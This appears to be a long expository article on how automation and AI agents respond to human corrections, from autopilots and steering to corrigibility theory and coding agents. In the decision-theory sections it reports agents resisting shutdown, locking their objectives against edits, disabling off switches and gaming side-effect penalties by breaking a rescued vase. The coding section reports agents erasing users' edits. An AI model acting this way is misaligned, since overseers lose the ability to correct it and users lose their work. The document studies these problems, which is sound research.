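The nine spent 95% of their viewing time on the video, compared with 82% for the other four, and their heart rates averaged 17 beats a minute above rest, compared with 3. Dehais and colleagues take this as a sign that conflict causes stress and narrows attention. The comparison is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. The four had stopped driving by then, which would lower anyone's heart rate. They had also looked at more parts of the screen from the start of the mission. Someone who watches only the video is likely to miss a battery warning and end up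 in a conflict, so the narrow attention could have come before the conflict.

The researchers warn about the small sample and the single type of event. Nine of the 13 operators persisted, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 90% for the share of such operators who would do so. The experiment shows that trained people can easily behave this way, but not how common the behavior is.

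Another alarm would probably not have helped people who had already missed three signs. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay tested "cognitive countermeasures" with ground robots. These briefly replace the display that the operator is staring at with an explicit message. They concluded that this was an efficient way to reduce excessive focus.

### Steering against the car

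Many cars now have lane centering, in which a motor steers the car toward a calculated path, usually the middle of the lane. The driver can steer at the same time. Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) explain in *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* that the usual controller is a feedback loop on the steering angle, which treats the driver's torque (turning force) as an external disturbance to reject.

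Carmakers reduce the controller's resistance to the driver in several ways. They keep the gains low so that a driver can overpower the motor, though a car with a weak steering controller doesn't follow curves well. They also switch off the integral term while the driver is steering, which avoids windup. A driver torque above a set threshold suspends the assistance, much like the force disconnects on airliners, except that the assistance resumes automatically when the torque drops.

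In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator with a motorized steering wheel and a virtual reality headset. The car traveled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane road, and the drivers had to overtake slower vehicles while avoiding oncoming traffic. In automated trials, the automation steered along a prerecorded path that led into a motorcyclist once per trial, so a driver who did nothing would crash.

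Each driver made four trips with each of two designs. In haptic shared control, the driver and the motor could both apply torque all the time. In traded control, the motor gave the driver full control when the driver's torque passed 0.2 newton-meters, and began to take over again after the torque had stayed below that level for a second. On an ordinary steering wheel, 0.2 newton-meters is about the torque from a 100-gram weight hung from the rim.

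The researchers recorded how strongly the two torques opposed each other and asked the drivers to rate each trip. On trips with more conflict, drivers agreed less with the statement that the car "understood my intentions". This was the only one of 15 predicted links between driving data and ratings that the experiment confirmed. Its p-value of 0.001 is low enough to remain significant after correcting for the higher chance of a false positive across 15 tests. The data showed no link between conflict and the feeling of working together with the car.

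As George and colleagues point out, the car didn't understand the drivers. It followed the same recording whatever the driver did, and the rating rose when the car happened to push against the driver less. A driver's feeling of being understood is therefore poor evidence that a controller takes the driver's wishes into account.

Traded control, which was meant to yield to the driver, did not measurably reduce the average conflict. Drivers also used more peak force and reacted later to the motorcyclist than they did with shared control, although the researchers had to define reaction time differently for the two designs. The drivers were students and researchers from one university, aged 23 to 36, and the paper describes its results as preliminary.

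People can treat the automation's push as a disturbance too. *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention* (Fricke, Griesche and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulator study of 40 drivers that tested an emergency system that turned the wheel when a collision was coming. On the first encounter, most drivers gripped the wheel hard or steered the other way, which made the system less effective. Most of them were not aware that it had intervened. The researchers then told the drivers to hold the wheel loosely, and significantly more of them did so on a second drive. The first reaction looked like a reflex, so drivers can resist the system before they have decided where the car should go.

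If the driver steers the car far enough from its planned path for long enough, Nakade and colleagues' controller adopts the deviation and plans a new path, for example along the next lane. Without this feature, a driver who changes lanes has to keep pulling on the wheel because the automation keeps pulling back toward the old lane. Five people drove a test car through a double lane change at 60 km/h, and their steering effort fell sharply when the feature was on. The sample was very small, and the researchers told everyone to change lanes, so the automation's original path was always wrong.

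The same controller also has a setting called competition, in which it resists more when the driver steers harder. In one test the driver could not leave the lane before the steering system reached its maximum torque. The researchers suggest that a car could briefly resist the driver in this way to prevent a collision. Automation with a torque sensor may therefore yield to the driver or resist, depending on how its designer uses the measurement.

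### Impedance control

A robot arm that works beside people has to give way when someone touches it, or it could hurt them. The most common method is **impedance control**, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to a point moving along its planned path. In Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the equation is

M(q̈ − q̈ᵣ) + B(q̇ − q̇ᵣ) + K(q − qᵣ) = h

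Here q is the arm's actual position, qᵣ is its planned position at that moment, and h is the person's push. One dot means speed and two dots mean acceleration. M, B and K are the inertia, damping and stiffness that the designer wants the person to feel.

If someone pushes steadily and the arm settles at a constant distance from its planned path, the first two terms are zero and K(q − qᵣ) = h. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per meter, a push of 20 newtons holds the arm 10 centimeters off its path. When the person lets go, h drops to zero and the spring returns the arm to that path.

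This is proportional control with damping. Without an integral term, the controller does not build up extra force during a push and release it when the person lets go, so the arm is much safer to push than an autopilot with auto-trim. But a correction lasts only as long as the push does. Someone who wants the arm 10 centimeters lower throughout a 15-second movement has to press with 20 newtons the whole time, and again each time the arm repeats the movement.

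| Controller | During a steady push | After the person lets go |
|---|---|---|
| Integral action | Gradually cancels the push | Swings the other way, then returns to the setpoint |
| Impedance control | Gives way in proportion to the push | Returns to the planned path |
| Path deformation | Gives way, and bends the nearby part of the path | Follows the bent path |
| Learning the objective | Gives way, and revises its estimate of the goal | Plans the rest of the task again |

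### A push as evidence

Losey and colleagues observe that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee to a table, and the person sitting there presses the arm down. The mug is probably too high. An arm under impedance control yields to the push and then goes back up.

In the paper's model, the person has an objective made up of several **features** of the task, such as the height of the mug, its tilt and the length of the path. Each feature has a weight, written θ, that says how much it matters. The person knows the weights and the robot does not, so the robot keeps an estimate and treats each push as an observation. (The off-switch game, a model from decision theory, also has a machine that is uncertain about a person's objective.)

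This gives an exact meaning to treating a push as a disturbance. The robot asks how likely the push would be under each possible objective. If it assumes that every push is equally likely under all of them, Bayes' rule leaves its estimate where it was. Say the robot gives a probability of 0.1 to the idea that the person wants the mug kept low. If a downward push is four times as likely from someone who wants that, the probability rises to

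(0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.31

If the push is equally likely either way, the probability stays at 0.1, however many times the person pushes.

An exact solution takes too long to compute on a moving arm, so Losey and colleagues use an approximation. The robot first works out what path the person seems to want, by bending its planned path in the direction of the push while keeping the two ends fixed. It then adds up each feature along both paths and changes its weights according to the difference:

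new θ = old θ + α(Φ_wanted − Φ_planned)

Φ stands for the feature totals along a path, and α sets how much the robot learns from one push. The robot then plans a new path using the new weights and follows it with the same springy controller.

Suppose the robot considers a single feature, closeness to the table, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planned path scores 0.2, the weight is 0 and α is 0.5. The person presses down, and the bent path scores 0.6. The weight becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2. If the best path under this weight scores 0.4 and the person presses again, more gently, toward 0.6, the weight rises to 0.3. If the next plan is low enough, the person stops pushing. The planned and actual paths are then identical, so the weight stays at 0.3. Under impedance control, it would have stayed at 0.

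The weight is a running total, like the integral in an ordinary controller, but it adds up the person's corrections instead of the controller's error, so the push changes the target.

In simulations with one unknown weight, the approximation did nearly as well as a much slower and more complete calculation. Its regret, meaning how far the result fell short of the best possible one, was 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the fuller method. The researchers also compared the approximation with only bending the path, which changes the stretch where the person pushed but teaches the robot nothing about the reason. After four corrections, the learning robot had inferred that it should keep the coffee away from a laptop, and it then planned the whole route accordingly.

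### The first user study: learning against impedance

Ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, tried both kinds of controller on a robot arm with seven joints. The arm carried a cup in three tasks, each with a different built-in mistake. In one it failed to keep the cup upright, in another it carried the cup too high above the table, and in the third it passed the cup over a laptop. Participants saw the path the arm was supposed to follow and had to correct the arm with as little contact as possible. They did each task twice with the learning controller and twice with the impedance controller.

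People used less force on the learning arm and spent less time in contact with it. The gap between the arm's actual path and the ideal one, measured on the relevant feature, was also smaller. All three differences had p-values below 0.0001. Those tests appear to count the 120 trials separately, though they came from only 10 people.

The questionnaire compared the 10 people directly, on a scale from 1 to 7 on which higher is better:

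| Rating | Impedance arm | Learning arm |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The gaps in the first two rows are large and statistically clear, and participants also found the learning arm less work to correct. The differences in the last two rows are small enough that they could be due to chance. Ten people are too few to show that the two arms were equally predictable, but the learning arm didn't have the large advantage in predictability that it had elsewhere.

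One participant's comment suggests why. After a hard push, the participant said, "it would seem to fall into another mode". The arm had changed its weights and planned a new path. It had no separate modes, but the participant could see only that it had started behaving differently. Pilots had a similar problem with autopilots that changed mode without a clear signal. A controller that learns from corrections removes one cause of conflict, but people then have to keep track of its changing target.

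Losey and colleagues chose the correct objective themselves because they couldn't measure what each participant really preferred. This made the cost easy to calculate, but it also made learning easier for the robot than it would be in a home. The arm always started with a wrong objective, the participants knew exactly what was wrong, and only one weight needed to change, for a feature already on the robot's list. A person at home might want something that isn't on the list, or might not know what they want until they see the arm move.

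The study also had no trials in which the robot's plan was right and somebody bumped into it. In such a trial, impedance control would correctly return the arm to its path, while the learning arm would treat the bump as a correction, much as the autopilot over the Everglades probably treated a nudge on the column. The experiment therefore supports learning from pushes that are known to be corrections, but it does not show how a robot should identify them.

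### The second study: the unintended part of a push

Even a deliberate push can include unintended motion. Someone who presses a cup toward the table may also tilt it by accident, and a robot that learns from every part of the push will treat tilting as acceptable.

Losey and colleagues fix this by updating only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. Suppose a push raises closeness to the table by 0.4 and lowers the score for keeping the cup upright by 0.1. With α at 0.5, the original rule raises the table weight by 0.2 and cuts the upright weight by 0.05. The modified rule, which they call one-at-a-time learning, raises the table weight by 0.2 and leaves the upright weight unchanged. In a simulation, a clumsy person who kept pulling the cup toward their own body had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps under the original rule and 3.56 under the modified one.

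Twelve people then tried both rules on the real arm. In the first task the arm carried the cup too high. In the second it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

When both features were wrong, the modified rule ended up with clearly better weights. When only the height was wrong, the modified rule was better at preserving the cup's angle, which was already correct, but it learned the height less accurately than the original rule. Across both tasks, it made fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants said they had to undo fewer mistakes.

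None of this made correcting the arm measurably easier. The researchers found no significant difference between the rules in force or contact time, and no overall difference in the quality of the executed movement. They had also told participants how each rule worked, so participants knew which one the arm was using, and this could have influenced the ratings.

The modified rule assumes that people try to fix one thing at a time. It also depends on a short list of features that make sense to a person. Losey and colleagues used two or three, and they say that larger sets, or features that people find unintuitive, need more work.

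### Robots with learned policies

Many newer robots have no hand-written list of features. A **vision-language-action model** is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Its target is the instruction, and nobody specifies in advance what should count as a disturbance.

*PRTS* (2026) describes such a model and reports what happened when people interfered with its work. While the robot was doing a block-placing task, researchers moved the block before the robot could grasp it, took it away while the robot was carrying it, and put it back at the start after the robot had finished and its arm was already returning. The robot then did the whole task again. In another test, after the robot had assembled three gears, a person moved one back to its original position, and the robot put it in again.

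The paper counts this as robustness, which is fair, because the researchers meant their changes as interference. But a reconciliation loop does the same thing when it replaces a deleted copy of a web server. Another task was to put a pair of shoes in a box and close it. If the owner took a shoe out to wear it, a robot that still had the old instruction might well pack it again. The tests didn't include an intervention that was supposed to last, so they can't show whether the model would respond to one differently. They were also informal, with about five trials for each of four tasks. The people moved objects but did not push the arm.

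Other researchers let a person take control of the robot and then train the policy on what the person did. Many existing methods treat these takeovers only as more examples to copy, so the robot may need to see many corrections in similar situations before it behaves differently in a new one.

*BEE* (2026) instead uses corrections to limit what the robot may try while it practices. A second model predicts how a person would correct a proposed movement and how consistent people's corrections are in each direction. If people always move the gripper to the same height but vary in how far left they put it, the robot must stay close to that height but can experiment with the sideways position. Like the modified rule for the Berkeley arm, this method tries to separate the intended part of a correction from the rest, but it looks for consistency over many corrections, while the Berkeley rule picks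 the biggest change in a single push. *BEE* scored 91.2% on average, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two alternatives, and needed the fewest human interventions on every real-world task.

*OopsieRecover* (2026) tries to work out why the person took over. The person corrects the robot, for instance when it fails to close a lid, and describes the intended behavior in words. A vision-language model, which handles images and text, then proposes explanations for the correction. The result consists of a condition for when the correction applies and a penalty for what to avoid. A correction about a mug might apply only while the robot is putting the mug down, and penalize tilting it. Separating the condition from the penalty keeps the correction from affecting everything else the robot does.

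A push on a robot's arm shows the direction of a correction and roughly how strongly the person feels about it, but the robot has to guess the reason. The spoken or written description gives the reason directly, like the entry in the insulin app that marks sugar as a treatment for low blood sugar.

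## Decision theory: when an AI agent's objective makes a human edit a disturbance

Whether an AI agent has a reason to undo a human edit depends on its objective, the standard by which it ranks outcomes. Decision theory identifies which choice ranks highest under a given objective, so it can show which designs would give an agent a reason to resist edits. It doesn't show how closely a real program follows its objective.

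### One file, two objectives

Suppose an agent looks after a settings file that can be in state A or B. The agent has set it to A. A person changes it to B when 10 steps of work remain. The agent can restore A, but this takes 2 steps, during which the file yields no reward.

An agent could have the objective of keeping the world in a fixed state, and earn 1 point for every step the file spends in A. Restoring the file to A earns 8 points and leaving it in B earns 0, so the agent restores it. The agent would make the same calculation if a disk fault had changed the file, so it treats the edit as a disturbance.

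Another possible objective gives the agent 1 point for every step the file spends in the state wanted by its **principal**, the person or organization it works for. The agent can't directly observe what the principal wants, so the edit serves as evidence. Let p be the probability, given the edit, that the principal wants B.

| Choice | Points if the principal wants A | Points if the principal wants B | Expected points |
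|---|---|---|---|
| Restore A | 8 | 0 | 8(1 − p) |
| Leave B | 0 | 10 | 10p |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 7 | 10 | 7(1 − p) + 10p |

If the agent can't ask, it restores A only when 8(1 − p) > 10p, or when p is below 8/18 (about 0.44).

The value of p depends partly on what the agent believed before the edit. If it gave B a probability of 0.1, it will leave the edit in place only if someone who wants B is more than 7.2 times as likely to make that edit as someone who doesn't. If it started at 0.01, the ratio has to be more than about 79. If it started at 0, no edit can change its choice, and it behaves exactly like the agent with the fixed objective.

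The last row of the table assumes that asking takes one step, during which the file is in B, and gets an honest answer. Asking is then better than restoring when p exceeds 1/11 (about 0.09), so an agent that can ask this quickly has much less reason to undo an edit without checking.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a more general version of the second agent's problem. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It can act without consulting the human, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's objective is the human's benefit, but only the human knows U.

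Suppose the robot assigns a 70% chance to the action being worth 4 and a 30% chance to it being worth −6. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the good action and blocks the harmful one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average. The researchers proved that when the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or harmful.

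The result holds only if the human presses the switch because the action is harmful. If the robot treats the human as part of the environment, pressing the switch half the time whatever U is, waiting is worth only 0.5. The robot then does better by acting immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this kind of interruption to a lightning strike.

They also derive a formula for the advantage of waiting, Δ, when the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

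Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows an action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, E means the average, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in the human's choice, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's reliability. The second is the loss the interruptions would cause if they were random. In these terms, a disturbance is an intervention for which the first term is zero.

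The human in the example may also make mistakes. If they make the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 2.8 − 4.6e, which is better than acting if e is below 0.39. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is worth 4, the limit drops to about 0.07. The paper uses a more realistic model, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Sometimes the robot should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off.

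Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure to do anything useful. In the simulations, this loss of usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the deference disappears

A robot that is certain an action is good gains nothing by waiting for a perfectly rational human, and loses by waiting for a less rational one. An agent that has learned all it can from watching people may likewise treat a later objection as their mistake, which is harmless if the agent's conclusions are right.

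*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can lead an agent to ignore a human's instructions. CIRL is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In the paper's example, an agent can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the agent calculates that the risky route is worth either 2 or 54. The agent is still uncertain which value is correct, but both are above 1, so it takes the risky route whatever the human says.

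This faulty agent loses 50 points in 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. It can't earn more than 2 in any other case, so the average is negative. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the agent decides for itself whether to obey. If the designers hard-code obedience, the human can recommend the safe route and shut the agent down if it takes the other route, which raises the average to 0.9. But the problem returns if the agent can find a path that avoids the point where the instruction applies.

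Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified part of the program instead of on a correct model of human values. The argument is persuasive for an off switch, since people most need one when something else in the design has failed. It is harder to apply to ordinary edits, which a hard-coded rule would have to distinguish from accidents. Force disconnects on airliners posed a similar problem when pilots bumped the column by accident.

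Even an agent with the right objective may bypass a rational human if it knows something the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has code for deleting some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the agent knows which version the code was written for.

| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
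|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the agent always asks, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, because the older code can do little damage and the human would otherwise block it on version 1.0, where it works.

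If the agent could tell the human which code it had, the human could approve only the two good combinations, and the average would be 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication can sometimes make the best agent defer less, and so can giving the human more information, unless the human learns everything the agent knows. They assume that asking carries no penalty, and cite earlier work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the original game's main results depend on this assumption too.

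### The incentive to keep a goal

The off-switch game assumes a robot whose objective is already to benefit the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a robot is a difficult open problem. An agent without that objective can respond to correction worse than a thermostat does, because the agent can plan ahead.

Before anyone has changed the file, the agent that values A for its own sake has 10 steps left. It can use one step to lock the file, which guarantees 9 points. If it doesn't, a person will change the file with probability q, and the agent will then use 2 steps to restore it. Without the lock, the agent earns 10 − 2q points on average, so locking the file is better if q is above 0.5.

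Now suppose the person might instead change the agent's objective to putting the file in B. The altered agent would put the file in B and keep it there, which is worth 0 by the present objective. Leaving the objective open to change is worth 10(1 − q), so the agent does better to spend a step locking it if q is above 0.1. In a simple loop, a person could intervene without opposition by changing the setpoint. A thermostat doesn't predict what will happen after someone turns the dial, but a planning agent can, and it ranks the result by its current objective.

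*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) makes the general argument. It calls an agent **corrigible** if the agent cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the usual incentives to resist. Those incentives remain even if the agent knows its programmers meant to give it a different goal, because the change still scores badly by its current goal.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) notes that a human edit is a disturbance only if the agent is confident in its execution as well as its goal. If the file agent is sure that A is right but suspects that it has written A incorrectly, a human edit may be a useful repair. Clark also argues that caring about people's welfare isn't enough to remove the incentive to prevent edits. Such a goal rules out harming people, but an agent could still find harmless ways to make them less likely to overrule it.

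Philosophers disagree about how strong the incentive is. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because once the agent drops a goal, it no longer has that goal to frustrate. This shows that changing goals need not be irrational, but the file agent still scores higher by locking its objective. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that agents with randomly chosen desires are biased toward preserving them, which is a much weaker result than a prediction about any particular agent.

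Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing an agent for resisting edits would still leave it a reason to look for forms of resistance that the penalties don't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

They also tried to build the right incentive into a shutdown button. If the agent earns too little for shutting down, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If it earns too much, it has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by misbehaving. The best-known compromise, **utility indifference**, adds a payment that makes the two cases equal:

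payment = expected value if nobody presses − expected shutdown value if somebody does

In the file example, the equivalent score adjustment would give the agent as many points after an edit as it expected without one, so it would gain nothing by restoring or locking the file.

Soares and colleagues found two problems with this compensation. Suppose the agent is waiting for a coin toss that is worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails, or 5 on average. It can build an arm that presses its own button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value if nobody presses rises to 10. The agent builds the arm because the compensation now gives it 10 after tails as well. It also has no reason to use any resources to make the machines it builds obey the button, because the compensation would make up for the damage if they didn't.

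*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to alter any goal so that an agent accepts shutdown without preventing or causing it, and extends the method to agents which that agent creates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the earlier negative results to agents that see only part of their situation.

An agent's response to overrides also depends on how it learns. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, when a supervisor sometimes replaces the program's chosen action. Some common algorithms train agents as though nobody will intervene, while others train them to avoid interventions that reduce their reward. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), two versions of the SARSA algorithm differ in this way, and an agent trained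 with one of them tries to disable the off switch. So an agent may ignore an override simply because its training method doesn't account for overrides.

### Penalties that make an agent block people

Some designers try to make agents cautious by penalizing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. In the version that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied, the agent's total reward at each step is

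task reward − β × (deviation from a baseline)

The baseline is the state of the world that the penalty uses for comparison, and β is the penalty's weight. If the baseline is the world as the agent first found it, the penalty creates a new setpoint covering everything in the agent's surroundings.

The test took place in a grid world that represents a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves along the belt toward a hungry customer, who will eat it at the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the sushi. But once the customer eats the dish, the world can never return to its starting state. With two of the three deviation measures, the agent took the sushi off the belt.

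The third measure avoided this only because its penalty had no effect on the agent's choice. The penalty depended solely on whether the agent could still return to the exact starting state. That was impossible whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

| Baseline | What the penalty compares with the present | Unwanted behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Takes the sushi away from the customer |
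| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Can undo its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Neither, in these tests |

The inaction baseline gives no penalty when the customer eats the sushi, because that would have happened without the agent. But this baseline failed in another test, where the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

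The stepwise baseline avoids both problems because it updates as the world changes. A person's edit becomes part of the baseline at the next step, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to reverse it. But if the task itself rewards keeping the file in A, the agent will still restore A.

In a separate test, every penalty with the starting-state baseline kept the agent from disabling its off switch, probably because doing so was irreversible. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under some penalties. The starting-state baseline was thus more reliable for shutdown, even though it had made the agent interfere with a customer's lunch. All these results come from very small simulated worlds, which show that an incentive exists but not how strong it would be elsewhere.

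Krakovna and colleagues expect similar interference from a method by Shah and colleagues that assumes people have already arranged the starting state to suit themselves. This is a sensible assumption about a vase that someone placed carefully on a table, but it becomes misleading when the owner picks the vase up, because the old position is then evidence of what the owner used to want.

### Goals that an agent can satisfy

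Many discussions of AI risk involve an agent that maximizes something without limit, such as the number of paperclips in the world. Pihlakas and a co-author (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, propose giving agents several setpoints instead, much as a body regulates temperature and hunger. The penalty on each objective is the square of its distance from the target, so too much is as bad as too little. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips can stop once it has made them. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes another project, which aims to give agents goals they can fulfill.

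The proposal has advantages. An agent with enough paperclips has no reason to take over more factories, and it loses points if it neglects one target to overshoot another. Pihlakas also argues that such an agent should expect its targets to change, and that one of its objectives could be to remain agreeable to its operators.

But an autopilot in altitude hold also has a goal that it can satisfy. It leaves the aircraft alone at 4,200 feet and trims against the crew when they push it lower. The file agent likewise does nothing while the file is in A. A setpoint limits how much an agent tries to achieve, but it doesn't make the agent accept corrections away from that setpoint.

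Penalizing an agent for reversing an operator's changes would help, but if the penalty for missing its target is squared, the agent may still reverse large corrections. Suppose an agent loses points equal to the square of any shortfall from three running servers, and loses 4 points if it reverses an operator's change. If the operator stops one server, restoring it recovers only 1 point, so the agent leaves it off. If the operator stops all three, restoring them recovers 9 points, so the agent switches them back on. The designers could raise the 4-point penalty, but they would need to know in advance how large a correction people might want to make.

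A reader commenting on the post raised a different problem. An AI's objective is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, with a penalty for effort, so it won't build a fortress around the bin to make sure they stay there. But it can easily copy itself without the penalty, and the copy will build the fortress. Pihlakas agreed that this could happen and replied that setpoints are necessary but not sufficient, and that an agent should also have several objectives and be held responsible for what its copies do.

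Pihlakas added that the customer probably expects someone to carry the paperclips away. This may be the most useful part of the reply, because it separates delivering a result from maintaining it. If the file agent earned 10 points once for putting the file in A, a later edit would not lower its score, so the agent would have no reason to respond. A task with an end avoids much of the conflict, although the agent may still resist interruptions before it finishes.

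Mathematical results also suggest caution about modest goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that the tendency to keep more options open extends to agents that accept any outcome above a threshold. This tendency holds across many possible goals, but not necessarily for every one.

Writing a setpoint into an agent's instructions may not be enough either. Pihlakas and colleagues gave language models simple, long-running tasks that required them to keep quantities near a target. The models often did this correctly for many steps, then began to maximize a single quantity and usually did not recover.

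### From autopilots to language-model agents

The conflict seen with autopilots also arises with any agent that keeps checking its work against a fixed target. If the target is "all tests pass" or "the file matches the plan", the agent can treat a person's edit as a fault to repair. If someone stops the agent after it has adjusted ten other files to fit the state it was aiming for, those files stay that way, much as an autopilot can leave the stabilizer out of trim.

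The feedback mathematics applies less well to a language model, which has no integral term that must grow while an error remains. The model may restore a file once, many times or never, depending on its instructions and training. No one has necessarily given it an explicit objective or a value of p, so the calculations above describe incentives it might have, and only experiments can show how it behaves.

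A language-model agent can also use information that an autopilot cannot receive. If a person explains in a comment beside the edit that state A crashes the payment system, the agent has far stronger evidence than the edit alone would give it. The agent can also ask a question, whereas the A300's autopilot could only measure the flight path and trim.

A force sensor on a control column at least shows that something is pushing on the column, but a changed file may not show who changed it. The edit could have come from the user, another agent, an automatic formatter or a faulty script, and Git records no author for an uncommitted edit.

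Even the agent that values what its principal wants can erase a human correction if it mistakes the correction for a glitch. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the principal wants B if a person made the edit, and a 10% chance if a program did. If h is the probability that a person made the edit, then the probability that the principal wants B is p = 0.1 + 0.8h. If the agent cannot ask, it restores A whenever h is below about 0.43.

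If the agent can ask and get an answer within one step, it asks whatever the value of h, because asking is better than restoring whenever p is above 0.09, and p is never below 0.1. But people often leave agents unattended, so an answer may take longer. If it takes five steps, asking is worth 3(1 − p) + 10p, and the agent restores A without asking whenever h is below about 0.29.

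## Coding agents: experiments and user reports on edited code

A coding agent takes a request in ordinary language, reads and changes the files of a software project, and runs commands and tests. People often edit the same files. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analyzed records of real coding sessions and found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of them.

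Suppose a person changes a timeout in a settings file from 30 seconds to 60. An agent can undo an edit like this in three ways.

- **Outdated copy.** The agent read the file before the edit and later saves its whole copy, so the 30 comes back.
- **Regeneration.** The agent rewrites that part of the file for some other reason and reproduces its own earlier version, which is still in its conversation history.
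- **Conflict with the task.** The agent sees the 60, finds that a test or an instruction calls for 30, and changes it back.

Only the conflict resembles disturbance rejection, because in that case the agent detects a difference from its target and acts to remove it. An agent that works from an outdated copy or regenerates the passage would erase the edit whatever number the person had typed, even one that helped with the task. The file ends up the same in all three cases, so a user who finds the edit gone often can't tell what happened, even though the remedies differ.

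### Outdated copies

Software engineers use the term "lost update" for an edit that is overwritten by an outdated copy. *REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can cause one while giving a paper a new title. A co-author rewrites another part of the document after the agent has read it. The agent then saves its earlier text with the new title, which erases the co-author's changes. The usual checks don't detect the loss because the document still compiles and the title is right.

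Coding agents also overwrite each other's changes. In an experiment in *Aegis OS* (2026), three agents started from the same version of a source file and wrote to it directly. The last agent to write erased the others' changes, so only one of the three new features remained.

A version check prevents this. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that gives each file a version number and raises it with every change. Before writing, an agent must state which version it last read. If the file has changed since then, the system rejects the write and returns the current text with the differences marked. It also briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work. Another precaution is to give each session its own copy of the project and merge the results afterwards, which the *Claude Code Complete User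 Handbook* (2026) calls the safest default for simultaneous work.

Chen and colleagues tested which faults ordinary merging misses. They had agents make small edits to documents written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and deliberately introduced faults, such as the removal of a protected subsection. They counted how many faults reached the saved document.

Their own system, RevGuard, uses an **edit contract**. A language model turns the request into a list of limits: the version of the document the edit applies to, the files the agent may change, the number of lines it may change and the passages it must keep. For a title change, the contract might allow two changed lines in one file and protect the author's name and two section labels. Conventional software then checks the exact result against these limits before saving it, and refuses to save it if the document has changed since the check.

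| Method | Tasks completed | Faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (a set of changed lines) with no guard | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patch tied to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Git merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Edit contract | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Edit contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |
| Replacing the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |

Git's 123 faults, none of them lost updates, came from tests in which the text merged cleanly but the result broke a rule, such as the limit on changed lines. In the 36 runs that tested simultaneous changes, Git completed the task every time and saved no faults, although the changes to the same file never overlapped. Because the researchers introduced the faults themselves, the counts can be used to compare the methods but not to estimate how often agents cause such damage on their own.

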